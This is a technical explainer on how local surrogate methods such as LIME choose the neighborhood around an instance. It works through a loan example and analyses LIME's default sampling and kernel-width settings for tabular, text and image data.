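# Choosing the Neighborhood for Local Surrogate Explanations

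## How a local surrogate explains one prediction

A local surrogate is a simple model, usually a linear formula or a small decision tree, that someone fits to the outputs of a complicated machine-learning model in the region around one input. Its coefficients then serve as the explanation of the complicated model's prediction for that input. The technique needs no access to the complicated model's internals, only the ability to run it, so it works equally well on a neural network, a random forest or a vendor's scoring service. Its best-known form is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. By January 2025 it had 21,343 citing papers, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

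The word "around" is the difficult part of that description. In the textbook chapter *LIME*, Christoph Molnar calls the choice of neighborhood the method's biggest problem, and a very small example shows why.

### One refused loan

A bank's model takes an applicant's yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands of dollars, and returns the probability that the applicant belongs to the class "approve". The bank lends if this probability is at least 0.5. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 20 gets a probability of 0.30 and wants to know why.

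The bank's model is the black-box model, $f$. An analyst can query it with any income and debt but does not inspect it. The applicant's income and debt are the instance, $x$. The analyst invents other applicants, one earning 43 and owing 17, another earning 36 and owing 22, and records what $f$ returns for each. These invented inputs are perturbations (also called samples or neighbors). The analyst then fits a linear formula to the recorded outputs. This formula is the local surrogate, $g$.

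The reader may look where the analyst cannot. Suppose $f$ starts at 0.30, adds 0.25 if debt is 18 or less, and adds 0.40 if income is 50 or more. Real models are less tidy, though random forests do have this staircase shape. The analyst spreads a very large number of perturbations evenly over a square centered on the applicant and fits an ordinary least-squares line. Three sizes of square give these results, with coefficients in approval probability per extra thousand dollars:

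| Perturbations reach | Income coefficient | Debt coefficient | $g$ at the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand either way | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 thousand either way | 0 | −0.032 | 0.38 |
| 20 thousand either way | +0.011 | −0.009 | 0.51 |

All three surrogates are fitted correctly, but they give different explanations. Depending on the surrogate, neither feature matters, only debt matters, or income matters slightly more than debt. The widest surrogate even predicts approval for the loan.

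The same thing happens with trained models. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on "half-moons", a standard test set of two interlocking crescents. They then fitted surrogates to 2,000 points drawn from circles of various sizes around one instance. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones.

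### What the fit minimizes

A square is a crude neighborhood, because a perturbation at its edge counts as much as one right beside the applicant. LIME lets influence fade with distance instead. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

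The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum, over all perturbations $z$, of the squared difference between the black box's output $f(z)$ and the surrogate's output $g(z')$, with each term weighted by $\pi_x(z)$. $G$ is the family of simple models being considered (here, all linear formulas in income and debt), and $\xi(x)$ is the model in $G$ with the lowest total of loss and penalty.

The prime on $z'$ marks a second, human-readable description of the same perturbation. A text classifier may take long vectors of numbers as input, while its surrogate takes a row of ones and zeros recording which words of the original sentence remain. In the loan example, the two descriptions can be the same.

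$\Omega(g)$ penalizes the complexity of $g$, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear formula. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit, with no penalty up to $K$ features and an infinite penalty beyond that. The penalty matters little when there are only two features, but with ten thousand words it keeps the explanation short enough to read.

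The weight comes from a kernel, a function that turns a perturbation's distance $D$ from the instance into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel width $\sigma$ (or bandwidth) sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With $\sigma = 5$, a perturbation 5 thousand dollars away gets weight 0.61, one 10 thousand away gets 0.14, and one 20 thousand away gets 0.0003. Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the 2 in the exponent's denominator, whereas *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) includes it, so converting a width from the first convention to the second means dividing it by $\sqrt{2}$.

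### Four choices behind the word "near"

Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) complain in *bLIMEy* that people mistake LIME's settings for the surrogate method itself. They split the method into modules that a user can swap: the data representation, the sampler, and the fitting step with its weights. The analyst has four choices to make about the neighborhood.

The analyst chooses the space in which to draw samples. Income and debt can stay plain numbers or become bins ("income between 30 and 50, yes or no"), and for a sentence the space is usually a row of on-off switches. The analyst also chooses the sampling distribution, which might be uniform over a square, a bell curve, or a reshuffling of the bank's own records. Its center need not be the applicant. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) point out in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME's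 tabular sampler draws without regard to the instance. Finally, the analyst chooses a distance and the kernel that converts it into a weight. The distance depends on the units, so if income is entered in dollars and debt in thousands of dollars, a 500-dollar difference in income outweighs almost any difference in debt.

### Sampling density times weight

The sampling distribution and the kernel look like separate dials. The fit depends only on their product. Write $p(z)$ for the density from which the analyst draws perturbations, and take $z' = z$ for simplicity. As the number of draws grows, the average loss approaches

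$$\int p(z)\,\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2\,dz ,$$

and $p$ and $\pi_x$ enter this only multiplied together. Double the density in some region, halve the weight there, and $g$ stays where it was. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, divide the product by its total to get a proper distribution,

$$\tilde p(z) = \frac{p(z)\,\pi_x(z)}{\int p(t)\,\pi_x(t)\,dt},$$

and show that drawing from $\tilde p$ with equal weights leads to the same surrogate, provided one rescales the complexity penalty to match. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, prove a similar equivalence for LIME's on-off samples. This product is the effective neighborhood, the region to which the analyst really fits the surrogate.

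It can sit some way from the instance. Take income alone, and suppose the analyst draws from a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then weights by a kernel centered on $x$. The product is another bell curve, with center

$$\frac{\sigma^2 m + s^2 x}{\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

If the bank's applicants earn 60 on average with a standard deviation of 20, and the kernel width is also 20, the effective neighborhood of the applicant who earns 40 is centered at 50, exactly where the bank's model has its income step. Narrowing the kernel to about 6.7 moves the center back to 42. Readers therefore can't learn much about where the surrogate applies from the kernel width unless they also know the sampling distribution.

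The equivalence concerns the expected loss. It does not determine how many perturbations land in the region, which is an older problem. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate an entire neural network. In an ordinary tree, few training examples reach the lower splits, so those splits are based on little data. TREPAN generated extra instances that met the conditions at that point in the tree and had the network label them, until it had at least 1,000 instances on which to base each split. On heart-disease records, its trees classified 81.8% of held-out cases correctly, against 71.0% and 74.6% for two algorithms that used only the training data. Its trees were also more accurate on the other three datasets. Laugel and colleagues cite this work as showing that denser local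 samples make a surrogate more accurate. That is probably right, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of denser sampling, because TREPAN also learned from the network's labels instead of the recorded ones and grew its trees in a different order. Craven and Shavlik report no run without the extra queries.

### Scoring the match

Ribeiro and colleagues ask that a surrogate have local fidelity, meaning that it should correspond to how the black box behaves in the vicinity of the instance. Turning this into a number takes a set of test points and a score. The usual score is $R^2$:

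$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \bigl(f(z)-\bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's average output on those points. As Gaudel and colleagues explain, 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than the best constant, and a negative value means it does worse than that constant.

In the loan example, the surrogate from the 5-thousand square has an $R^2$ of 0.63 on its own square, and the surrogate from the 20-thousand square has an $R^2$ of 0.62 on its own. These scores are nearly equal even though the explanations disagree, so $R^2$ doesn't help choose between them. (In the smallest square, the black box's output never varies, so $R^2$ is undefined.) When the surrogate from the 20-thousand square is scored on the points of the 5-thousand square, its $R^2$ is −1.2.

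This is why local fidelity needs a stated set of points. Laugel and colleagues draw points uniformly from a ball around the instance, regardless of how the surrogate was fitted, and measure how accurately the surrogate reproduces the black box's classes there. Tan and colleagues also use a ball, but compute $1/(1+\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the average squared gap between the two outputs. This formula tends to give high scores when the outputs are probabilities, because the squared gaps are small. The wide loan surrogate, which has an $R^2$ of −1.2, scores 0.97 by this formula on the same points.

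A better fitting method cannot remove a surrogate's dependence on the neighborhood. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If a surrogate tracks the black box closely in one neighborhood, there is always another neighborhood where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model over the whole input space. This bound is trivial only if the black box itself belongs to the simple family and so needs little explanation.

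### Three questions a neighborhood can serve

If no neighborhood is right in general, the choice must depend on what someone wants to know. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, give the example of a refused credit application. The customer may want to know how they differ from similar people whose applications succeeded, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that every explanation method should answer a specific question. For local surrogates, three questions cover most cases.

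*How does the output change under tiny changes to the instance?* This question calls for a very small neighborhood centered on $x$. Gaudel and colleagues show that if $f$ is smooth there and the perturbations come from a continuous distribution that closes in on $x$, the coefficients of a linear surrogate tend to the gradient of $f$, its rate of change in each feature. The advantage is that the coefficients have an exact meaning. But a staircase function has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the refused applicant learns that neither income nor debt matters, which is true for tiny changes but doesn't help the applicant.

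*How does the model behave across plausible cases like this one?* Answering this question requires a wider neighborhood that leaves out implausible cases. The widest square in the loan example includes people who earn 20 and owe 40. Suppose such people almost never appear in the bank's records, because nobody would lend them that much. The data manifold is the part of the input space where real data lie, including the dependences between features. A perturbation is off-manifold if real data would almost never produce it. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make this precise in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If $d$ hidden factors drive $n$ measured features, with little noise, the features must satisfy $n-d$ constraints, and combining values from different records will usually break them. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) accordingly asks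 for neighbors that are both close to the instance and faithful to the observed data. Researchers disagree about whether every surrogate needs such neighbors.

*What separates this instance from the other class?* This question is about the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, which may be some distance from the instance. Laugel and colleagues therefore find the nearest point with a different prediction and draw their perturbations around it. For the applicant, that point is at an income of 40 and a debt of 18. It provides a counterfactual explanation, a description of what would have to change for a different prediction. Bordt and colleagues count this among the few kinds of explanation with a clear meaning. A surrogate fitted around the point also shows the direction of the boundary there. When it is fitted within 5 thousand dollars of the point, income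 gets a coefficient of zero, so a small raise would not have got this applicant the loan.

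## What LIME samples and weights by default

If an analyst sets no options, LIME's defaults determine all four choices. On numerical tables, LIME then samples nearly the whole range of the training data and weights the samples almost evenly, so the surrogate describes a much larger region than "local" suggests. Simple arithmetic shows this once the defaults are known, but published descriptions of them disagree.

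### The tabular procedure

Garreau and von Luxburg describe LIME's procedure for tabular data step by step. It starts from training data, which doesn't have to be the data used to train the black box. In the loan example, it could be the bank's past applications. Suppose the income quartiles in those records are 50, 60 and 72 thousand, and the debt quartiles are 10, 18 and 30 thousand.

1. LIME cuts each feature into four bins at its quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the records. It stores the mean and standard deviation of the records in each bin. The refused applicant, who earns 40 and owes 20, falls into the bins "income ≤ 50" and "18 < debt ≤ 30".
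2. For each perturbation, LIME draws one bin per feature at random, independently of the other features.
3. The black box needs actual numbers, so LIME draws a value inside each chosen bin. The value comes from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with the bin's own mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges.
4. LIME records a 1 for each feature whose bin matches the applicant's and a 0 for each feature whose bin doesn't. This row of ones and zeros is the human-readable description $z'$.
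5. LIME queries the black box at the drawn numbers and gives the result the weight $\exp(-k/2\sigma^2)$, where $k$ is the number of zeros in the row.
6. After collecting 5,000 samples, the first of which is the instance itself, LIME fits a linear formula to the ones and zeros.

LIME fits a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the default penalty is too small to matter with 5,000 samples, unless the kernel is very narrow.

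Distance now depends only on bins. An income of 12 counts as identical to the applicant's 40, while incomes of 51 and 200 count as equally different from it. Two applicants who share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but an applicant who crosses a bin boundary can get a completely different one. The independent draws in step 2 also erase any link between income and debt, which is a problem when samples need to be realistic.

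Garreau and von Luxburg describe LIME as choosing among the bins with equal probability, but the package's source file for tables, *lime tabular*, draws each bin in proportion to its share of the training records. The two rules agree for a continuous feature cut at its quartiles, but differ when many records have the same value. If 60% of the bank's applicants have never missed a payment, an applicant with a clean record keeps that bin in 60% of the samples instead of 25%.

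### The default width

LIME's documentation gives the default kernel width for tables as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and the source file computes the same thing. With $d$ columns,

$$\sigma = 0.75\sqrt{d}.$$

Some papers misstate the default width. Garreau and von Luxburg give $\sqrt{0.75d}$ in the paper that describes the procedure above, and their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), gives $0.75d$. These errors don't affect their theorems, which hold for any width, but a reader who uses either formula, or 0.75 without the square root, will not reproduce the software's behavior.

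The factor of 2 in the kernel is also easy to get wrong. The source file computes the weight as the square root of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, which equals $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$. Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the 2, so in their convention the same kernel has a width of about $1.06\sqrt{d}$. Putting the software's $0.75\sqrt{d}$ into their formula doubles the exponent, so the weights fall faster with distance.

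In the binned procedure the squared distance $D^2$ is just $k$, the number of features that changed bin. Substituting the default width gives

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2 \cdot 0.5625\,d}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{1.125\,d}\right).$$

Since $k$ can't exceed $d$, the weight is at least $\exp(-1/1.125)$, or about 0.41, however many columns the table has.

### Ten features with four bins each

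In a table with ten continuous features, each sampled value falls outside the instance's bin with probability 3/4, so the average sample has 7.5 changed features. The chance that none changes is $(1/4)^{10}$, about one in a million. A full run draws 4,999 random samples, and the chance that at least one shares all the instance's bins is about 1 in 210.

| Features that changed bin | Share of samples | Weight |
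|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.35% | 0.91 to 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 14.6% | 0.59 |
| 7 | 25.0% | 0.54 |
| 8 | 28.2% | 0.49 |
| 9 | 18.8% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.41 |

Under the default kernel, a sample that has nothing in common with the instance gets 41% of the instance's own weight. Such samples outnumber those with three or fewer changes by about 16 to 1.

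The effective neighborhood makes the comparison exact. The weight is a product of one factor per feature, so after weighting the features are still independent, and each has left the instance's bin with probability

$$\frac{\tfrac34\, e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}}{\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\, e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

The denominator is a constant that appears in all of Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas. For ten features at the default width, the fraction is 0.733, so the kernel lowers the average number of changed features per sample from 7.5 to 7.3. For a hundred features, the average drops from 75 to 74.8. The default kernel lowers the average by less than a fifth of a feature, however many features the table has.

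Sokol and Flach (*Explainability Fact Sheets*, 2020) describe LIME's tabular samples as "more of a global rather than a local neighbourhood" and add that the weighting counterbalances this. They are right about the samples, but at the default width the weighting counterbalances very little.

The competing width formulas turn out to matter less than one might fear, with one exception:

| Width formula | Width for ten columns | Lowest possible weight | Average changed features after weighting |
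|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75\sqrt{d}$ (the software) | 2.37 | 0.41 | 7.3 |
| $\sqrt{0.75d}$ | 2.74 | 0.51 | 7.4 |
| $0.75d$ | 7.5 | 0.91 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0001 | 5.5 |

An unscaled kernel width of 0.75 would make a real difference, but more than half the features of the average sample would still lie outside the instance's bins, because there are so few close samples to weight heavily.

### What a default coefficient compares

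With weights this even, a default coefficient has a simple reading. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle at values they can write down explicitly. When the weights are all equal and each feature has $p$ bins, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\,\big|\,\text{feature } j \text{ in the instance's bin}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

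Both averages run over all the samples, and the other features can take any value in the data. The right-hand side simplifies to the black box's average output when feature $j$ is in the instance's bin, minus its average output when feature $j$ is in some other bin.

The loan model, with its base of 0.30 and its bonuses of 0.25 for low debt and 0.40 for high income, shows what this does. Half of the samples get the debt bonus and three quarters get the income bonus, so the overall average is 0.725. Samples in the applicant's income bin never get the income bonus and average 0.425. The gap is −0.30, and multiplying by 4/3 gives −0.40 for "income ≤ 50". The same calculation gives −0.17 for "18 < debt ≤ 30". (The software's actual weights lead to the same two numbers here, because the loan model simply adds its two steps.)

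Default LIME therefore ranks income as the main reason for the refusal and debt second, even though the applicant's easiest route to approval is to pay off 2 thousand dollars of debt. The square that reached 5 thousand dollars either way gave income no role. Neither result is a mistake. The default compares the applicant's income bracket with everyone else's at the bank, and incomes in the other brackets do raise the model's output by 0.40.

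The default explanation is local in that it mentions only the bins that contain the instance. Sokol and colleagues attribute part of LIME's locality to this step. The linear formula has a term for whether the income is in the applicant's own bin, but no separate term for "income between 60 and 72". The surrogate's target is still an average over a reshuffled version of the whole dataset, so a default coefficient does not measure the effect of a small change to the instance.

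### The mode without bins

Setting `discretize_continuous=False` turns off the binning. LIME then draws each continuous feature from a Gaussian with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and fits the surrogate to the sampled values in units of standard deviations. It also measures distance in those units, so the distance doesn't depend on whether a feature is recorded in dollars or thousands of dollars, but the default kernel width stays the same.

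The earlier formula for the product of two bell curves now applies, with a sampling variance of 1 and a kernel variance of $0.5625d$ in standard-deviation units. The center of the effective neighborhood therefore lies a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5625\,d}$$

of the way from the data mean to the instance. With two columns this is 47%. With ten it is 15%, and with fifty it is 3%. Suppose again that the bank's applicants earn 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the table has ten columns, an explanation for someone who earns 40 rests on a neighborhood centered at an income of 57, with a spread of 18.4, barely narrower than the data's own 20. The square root in the width formula causes this. Squared distances add up across features, so the kernel has to widen as columns are added if it is to keep any samples at all, and a wider kernel is flatter along each single feature. In *Explaining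 the Explainer*, where the weights use distances between the actual values, Garreau and von Luxburg find the same kind of shifted center in their formula for the coefficients.

The option `sample_around_instance=True` moves the center of the sampling Gaussian to the instance, but LIME still uses the standard deviation of the whole training set, which Sokol and colleagues note weakens the locality. With ten columns, the effective neighborhood is then centered at 40 and still has a spread of 18.4.

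In the source file, this option has an effect only when binning is off. If an analyst sets it but leaves binning on, LIME uses the default without a warning.

This probably explains some of the disagreement in the literature. Sokol and colleagues describe the mode without bins as normal sampling around the instance, which is true only with the option set. Molnar's textbook chapter describes samples drawn from the training data's center of mass, which is the default in that mode. The software's documentation doesn't help much. Its general description of the tabular explainer covers Gaussian draws around the data mean, although binning is on by default. Its description of the function that produces an explanation states that LIME perturbs features "from the instance", which suggests that the samples are centered there.

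Molnar calls sampling from the center of the data problematic but gives one reason in its favor. Widely spread samples are more likely to include some whose predictions differ from the instance's, which gives the surrogate variation to fit. The staircase in the loan example shows why this matters, since the smallest square returned two zeros. A wide default protects the user from an empty explanation, but the explanation then describes the model's behavior away from the instance.

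### Other packages

"LIME with default settings" can also mean different things in different packages. The R package `lime`, introduced in Data Imaginist's *Announcing lime* (2017), is not a direct port of the Python code. Its current versions use Gower's distance by default, which scales each feature's difference to lie between 0 and 1 and averages the results. A sample's weight is one minus that distance, so the default has no kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg mention two more R packages: `iml`, whose version of LIME has no bins, and `localModel`, which chooses its bins separately for each instance.

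Wrappers can also change the defaults. DIANNA, a Python toolkit, calls the original LIME package but sets the kernel width for tabular data to 25 (*Source code for lime_tabular*). With ten binned features, every sample then gets a weight of at least 0.99, so the kernel has almost no effect.

### Text and images

For text, LIME makes samples by deleting words from the original. It first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which ones. By default, it removes every occurrence of a chosen word. If the black box depends on word order, the analyst can set LIME to treat each position separately and replace each deleted word with a placeholder. LIME again draws 5,000 samples by default.

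The distance is the cosine distance between the sample's row of ones and zeros and the original's row of all ones. If a fraction $r$ of the words remains, this distance is $1-\sqrt{r}$. The code multiplies the distance by 100 before applying the kernel, which is why the documentation lists a width of 25 even though the distance itself never exceeds 1. A text that has lost a tenth of its words gets weight 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02.

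This makes the text default much more local than the tabular one. A tenth of the samples lose no more than about a tenth of their words, so many stay close to the original, and the weights fall close to zero for distant samples. In a long text, samples lose half of their words on average, or about 30% when the average is weighted.

For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighboring pixels that look alike. For each sample, it keeps each patch with probability one half and fills the others with their own average color, unless the analyst picks a different color. The defaults are 1,000 samples, cosine distance and a kernel width of 0.25. The image code doesn't multiply the distance by 100 as the text code does, so this width gives the same kernel as for text.

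The neighborhood is still quite different, because deciding whether to hide each patch by a coin toss makes the number of hidden patches cluster around half. In a picture with 50 patches, about 97% of the samples hide between 18 and 32 of them. The weights fall from 0.73 at 18 hidden patches to 0.28 at 32, but almost no samples are close to the original, so weighting only moves the average from 25 hidden patches to about 24. An image explanation from LIME therefore describes how the classifier responds to pictures with roughly half their patches hidden.

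## Setting the kernel width

Analysts who depart from LIME's defaults often change the kernel width first. A narrow kernel fits the surrogate close to the instance but leaves few samples with any weight, while a wide kernel keeps more samples, many of them far away. How much each drawback matters depends on the black box, and a one-feature example is simple enough to work out by hand.

### A parabola at x = 2

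Let the black box be $f(x) = x^2$ and the instance $x = 2$, where the gradient is 4. The samples come from a standard normal distribution, as they do in LIME for a standardized feature when binning is off.

The effective neighborhood is then a bell curve with center and variance

$$m = \frac{2}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. Write a sample as $z = m + u$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance $v$. Then $z^2 = m^2 + 2mu + u^2$. The covariance of $u$ with the middle term is $2mv$, and its covariance with $u^2$ is zero because the bell curve is symmetric. Dividing by $v$ gives

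$$\text{slope} = 2m = \frac{4}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

This is the gradient of the parabola at $m$ rather than at the instance. At $\sigma = 0.75$, LIME's default for a single column, the center $m$ is 1.28 and the slope is 2.56. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope is 3.96, close to the true gradient.

The price is in samples. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted set is worth:

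$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all $n$ weights are equal, this comes to $n$, and if one sample holds all the weight, it comes to 1. For many samples it is close to $n$ times the squared average weight, divided by the average squared weight. Garreau and von Luxburg give the average weight in closed form in *Explaining the Explainer*, and here it is

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{1+\sigma^2}\right).$$

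Squaring the kernel gives another kernel of width $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, so the formula for the average weight also gives the average squared weight. At $\sigma = 0.75$, the average weight is 0.167 and the average squared weight is 0.098, so 5,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 1,400. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the averages are 0.0137 and 0.0096, and the effective sample size falls to about 100.

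| Kernel width | Center | Slope | Effective samples | Slope with LIME's ridge penalty | Spread between runs, smooth $f$ | Spread between runs, bumpy $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 4,290 | 0.80 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 2.56 | 1,410 | 2.55 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| 0.3 | 1.83 | 3.67 | 340 | 3.49 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 3.96 | 98 | 1.60 | 0.010 | 0.36 |

The spread columns give the standard deviation of the slope across repeated runs with new samples. For the smooth parabola, the spread falls as the kernel narrows, even though the effective sample size drops sharply. The black box adds no measurement error, so every sample lies exactly on the curve. A short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so a hundred points are enough to estimate its slope precisely.

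Real black boxes are often less smooth. The last column adds fine-grained bumps with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the parabola, roughly like the small steps a random forest might produce. The spread is now nine times larger at width 0.1 than at 0.75, because the bumps stay the same size while the line has a shorter stretch of input over which to average them out. So the familiar trade-off between locality and stability depends on the black box being rough, or on samples being so scarce that the fit breaks down.

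The ridge penalty separately shrinks the slope, multiplying it by $S/(S+1)$, where $S$ is the total weight times the variance $v$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the total weight is only 69 and $S$ is 0.68, so the penalty removes 60% of the slope. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) show the same distortion in *OptiLIME* and argue for dropping the penalty, because ridge regression helps when data are noisy and a black box's outputs contain no noise. Their argument is sound for a smooth function of a few features. But with more features than effective samples, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, so dropping the penalty replaces shrunken coefficients with arbitrary ones.

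Statistics has a standard answer for balancing the two errors. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025), a study of kernel-weighted estimates in reliability engineering, writes the squared error as a variance that falls with the product of width $w$ and sample count $N$, plus a bias that grows as a power of $w$. Minimizing the sum gives

$$w = \left(\frac{a}{2bpN}\right)^{1/(2p+1)},$$

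which with $p = 2$ shrinks as $N^{-1/5}$. Halving the width would therefore take 32 times as many samples. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on how rough and how curved the function is, and an analyst who knew that about the black box would hardly need the surrogate.

### Widths in simulated and real data

Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* tests kernel widths on black boxes whose correct local coefficients are known. The experiments use the R package with Euclidean distance and no binning. In the simplest one, the target follows a sine-like wave in one feature and does not depend on another. At one instance on a falling stretch of the wave, a line with slope −4.5 describes the random forest well, and LIME recovers this slope at a kernel width of 0.08. At width 2, LIME's average slope is +0.64. An analyst using the wider kernel would tell the user that raising the feature raises the prediction,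 when at this instance raising the feature lowers the prediction.

In a second simulation, the target is linear in three features and the black box is a linear regression. Very small widths fail completely, but all others give nearly the right coefficients. Four exact points are enough to determine a linear formula in three features, so roughness can't explain the failure. The likely cause is a penalty in the fit or too few samples with usable weight.

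The most informative example is a model in which one feature has slope 5 up to a threshold and slope 0 beyond it. Kopper fits a piecewise-linear regression as the black box and explains instances on both sides of the threshold. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recover the right slope, though the upper limit varies by instance. With wider kernels, the estimated slope drifts toward 2.5, the average of the two slopes, which is wrong on both sides. Below 0.1, the coefficients vary greatly across 100 repeated fits. When the slope changes twice, the usable range is narrower. Kopper concludes that the best width is the smallest one that gives stable coefficients.

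That rule is hard to apply to real data. Kopper trains a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., runs LIME many times at each width from almost 0 to 20 with three features per explanation, and plots how often each feature makes the top three. Ideally the plot has an unstable region on the left, a stable local one in the middle and a stable global one on the right. One instance roughly fits this pattern, with temperature, wind speed and the weather situation appearing most often between widths 0.5 and 1. A few others have a less convincing middle region. Many have no middle region, and their explanations change directly from unstable to global as the width grows. At large widths temperature and humidity always appear, joined by either season or wind speed.

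No one knows the correct local explanations for the bicycle forest, so this experiment can't show whether LIME missed them or the forest has no simple local behavior at those points. Either way, no width gives the user a linear explanation for such an instance that is both local and repeatable with these samples.

Kopper also tried the R package's default, Gower's distance without a kernel. It acted as a global surrogate and failed to recover the local coefficient. Because the default has no kernel, an R user who wants to tune the width must first change the distance.

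### What extra features do to distance

A width that works for one feature can leave almost nothing in a table with several. Take the most favorable case, an instance at the mean of $d$ independent standardized features. Each feature multiplies the effective sample size by

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+2}}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.1$ this factor is 0.14, so 5,000 samples give about 100 effective samples with two features and about two with four features. At $\sigma = 0.75$ the factor is 0.77, which leaves about 360 effective samples with ten features and about two with thirty features. Instances away from the mean have even fewer effective samples.

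The analyst could widen the kernel in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, as LIME does, but with many features, most samples are at similar distances from the instance. In the same setting with two features, 95% of samples lie between 0.2 and 2.7 standard deviations from the instance. With 100 features, 95% lie between 8.6 and 11.4. The farthest of these is only a third farther away than the nearest, so the instance no longer has a distinct group of close neighbors.

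No kernel width fixes this. LIME's default for 100 columns is 7.5, which gives samples at the near end of that range a weight of 0.52 and those at the far end 0.32, so the fit is close to global. With a width of 1, the weight at the near end is about a trillion times the weight at the far end. A handful of samples then determines the fit, even though none of them is close to the instance. Kopper gives this effect as one reason the bicycle explanations look alike for different days.

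Choosing fewer features for the final explanation doesn't help, since LIME computes distances from all the columns before it selects any. For data with categorical columns, Kopper describes a distance that takes the Euclidean distance over the numerical features and adds a constant $\lambda$ for every categorical mismatch. That constant works as a second kernel width, because it sets how far away a person with a different job or marital status is.

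### Coefficients that vanish or change sign

With binned features, changing the kernel width can change how important features appear relative to one another. Garreau and von Luxburg study a version of LIME that bins the features but computes weights from the actual values, and they derive its coefficients for a linear black box. Each coefficient is proportional to the true one, but the factor depends on the width and on where the instance lies in its bin. They test the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight irrelevant features. At width 1, the coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1, though both features matter equally. At width 0.53, the second coefficient is zero but the first is not.

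A binned coefficient compares samples inside the instance's bin with samples outside it. As the kernel width changes, the center of the effective neighborhood moves between the data mean and the instance. If the center lands exactly in the middle of the bin, the samples above the bin balance those below it. A linear black box then has the same average output inside and outside the bin, so the coefficient is zero however steep the function is, and nothing in the output alerts the user. For example, if a standardized feature has the value 0.5, in a quartile bin that runs from 0 to 0.674, the center reaches the middle of the bin, 0.337, when the kernel width is 0.69.

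LIME itself bases each sample's weight on how many features changed bins, not on distance. Garreau and von Luxburg's later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proves that with these weights, the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients for a linear black box, apart from sampling noise and the penalty. The number of bins can still reduce a coefficient to zero. With evenly spread data and an instance near the center, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

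For nonlinear black boxes, the kernel width affects LIME's explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regression on a wine dataset and ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths. One of the four coefficients they plot changes sign as the kernel widens. At large widths, all the coefficients settle at differences in average output, and LIME's default width gives coefficients close to these values.

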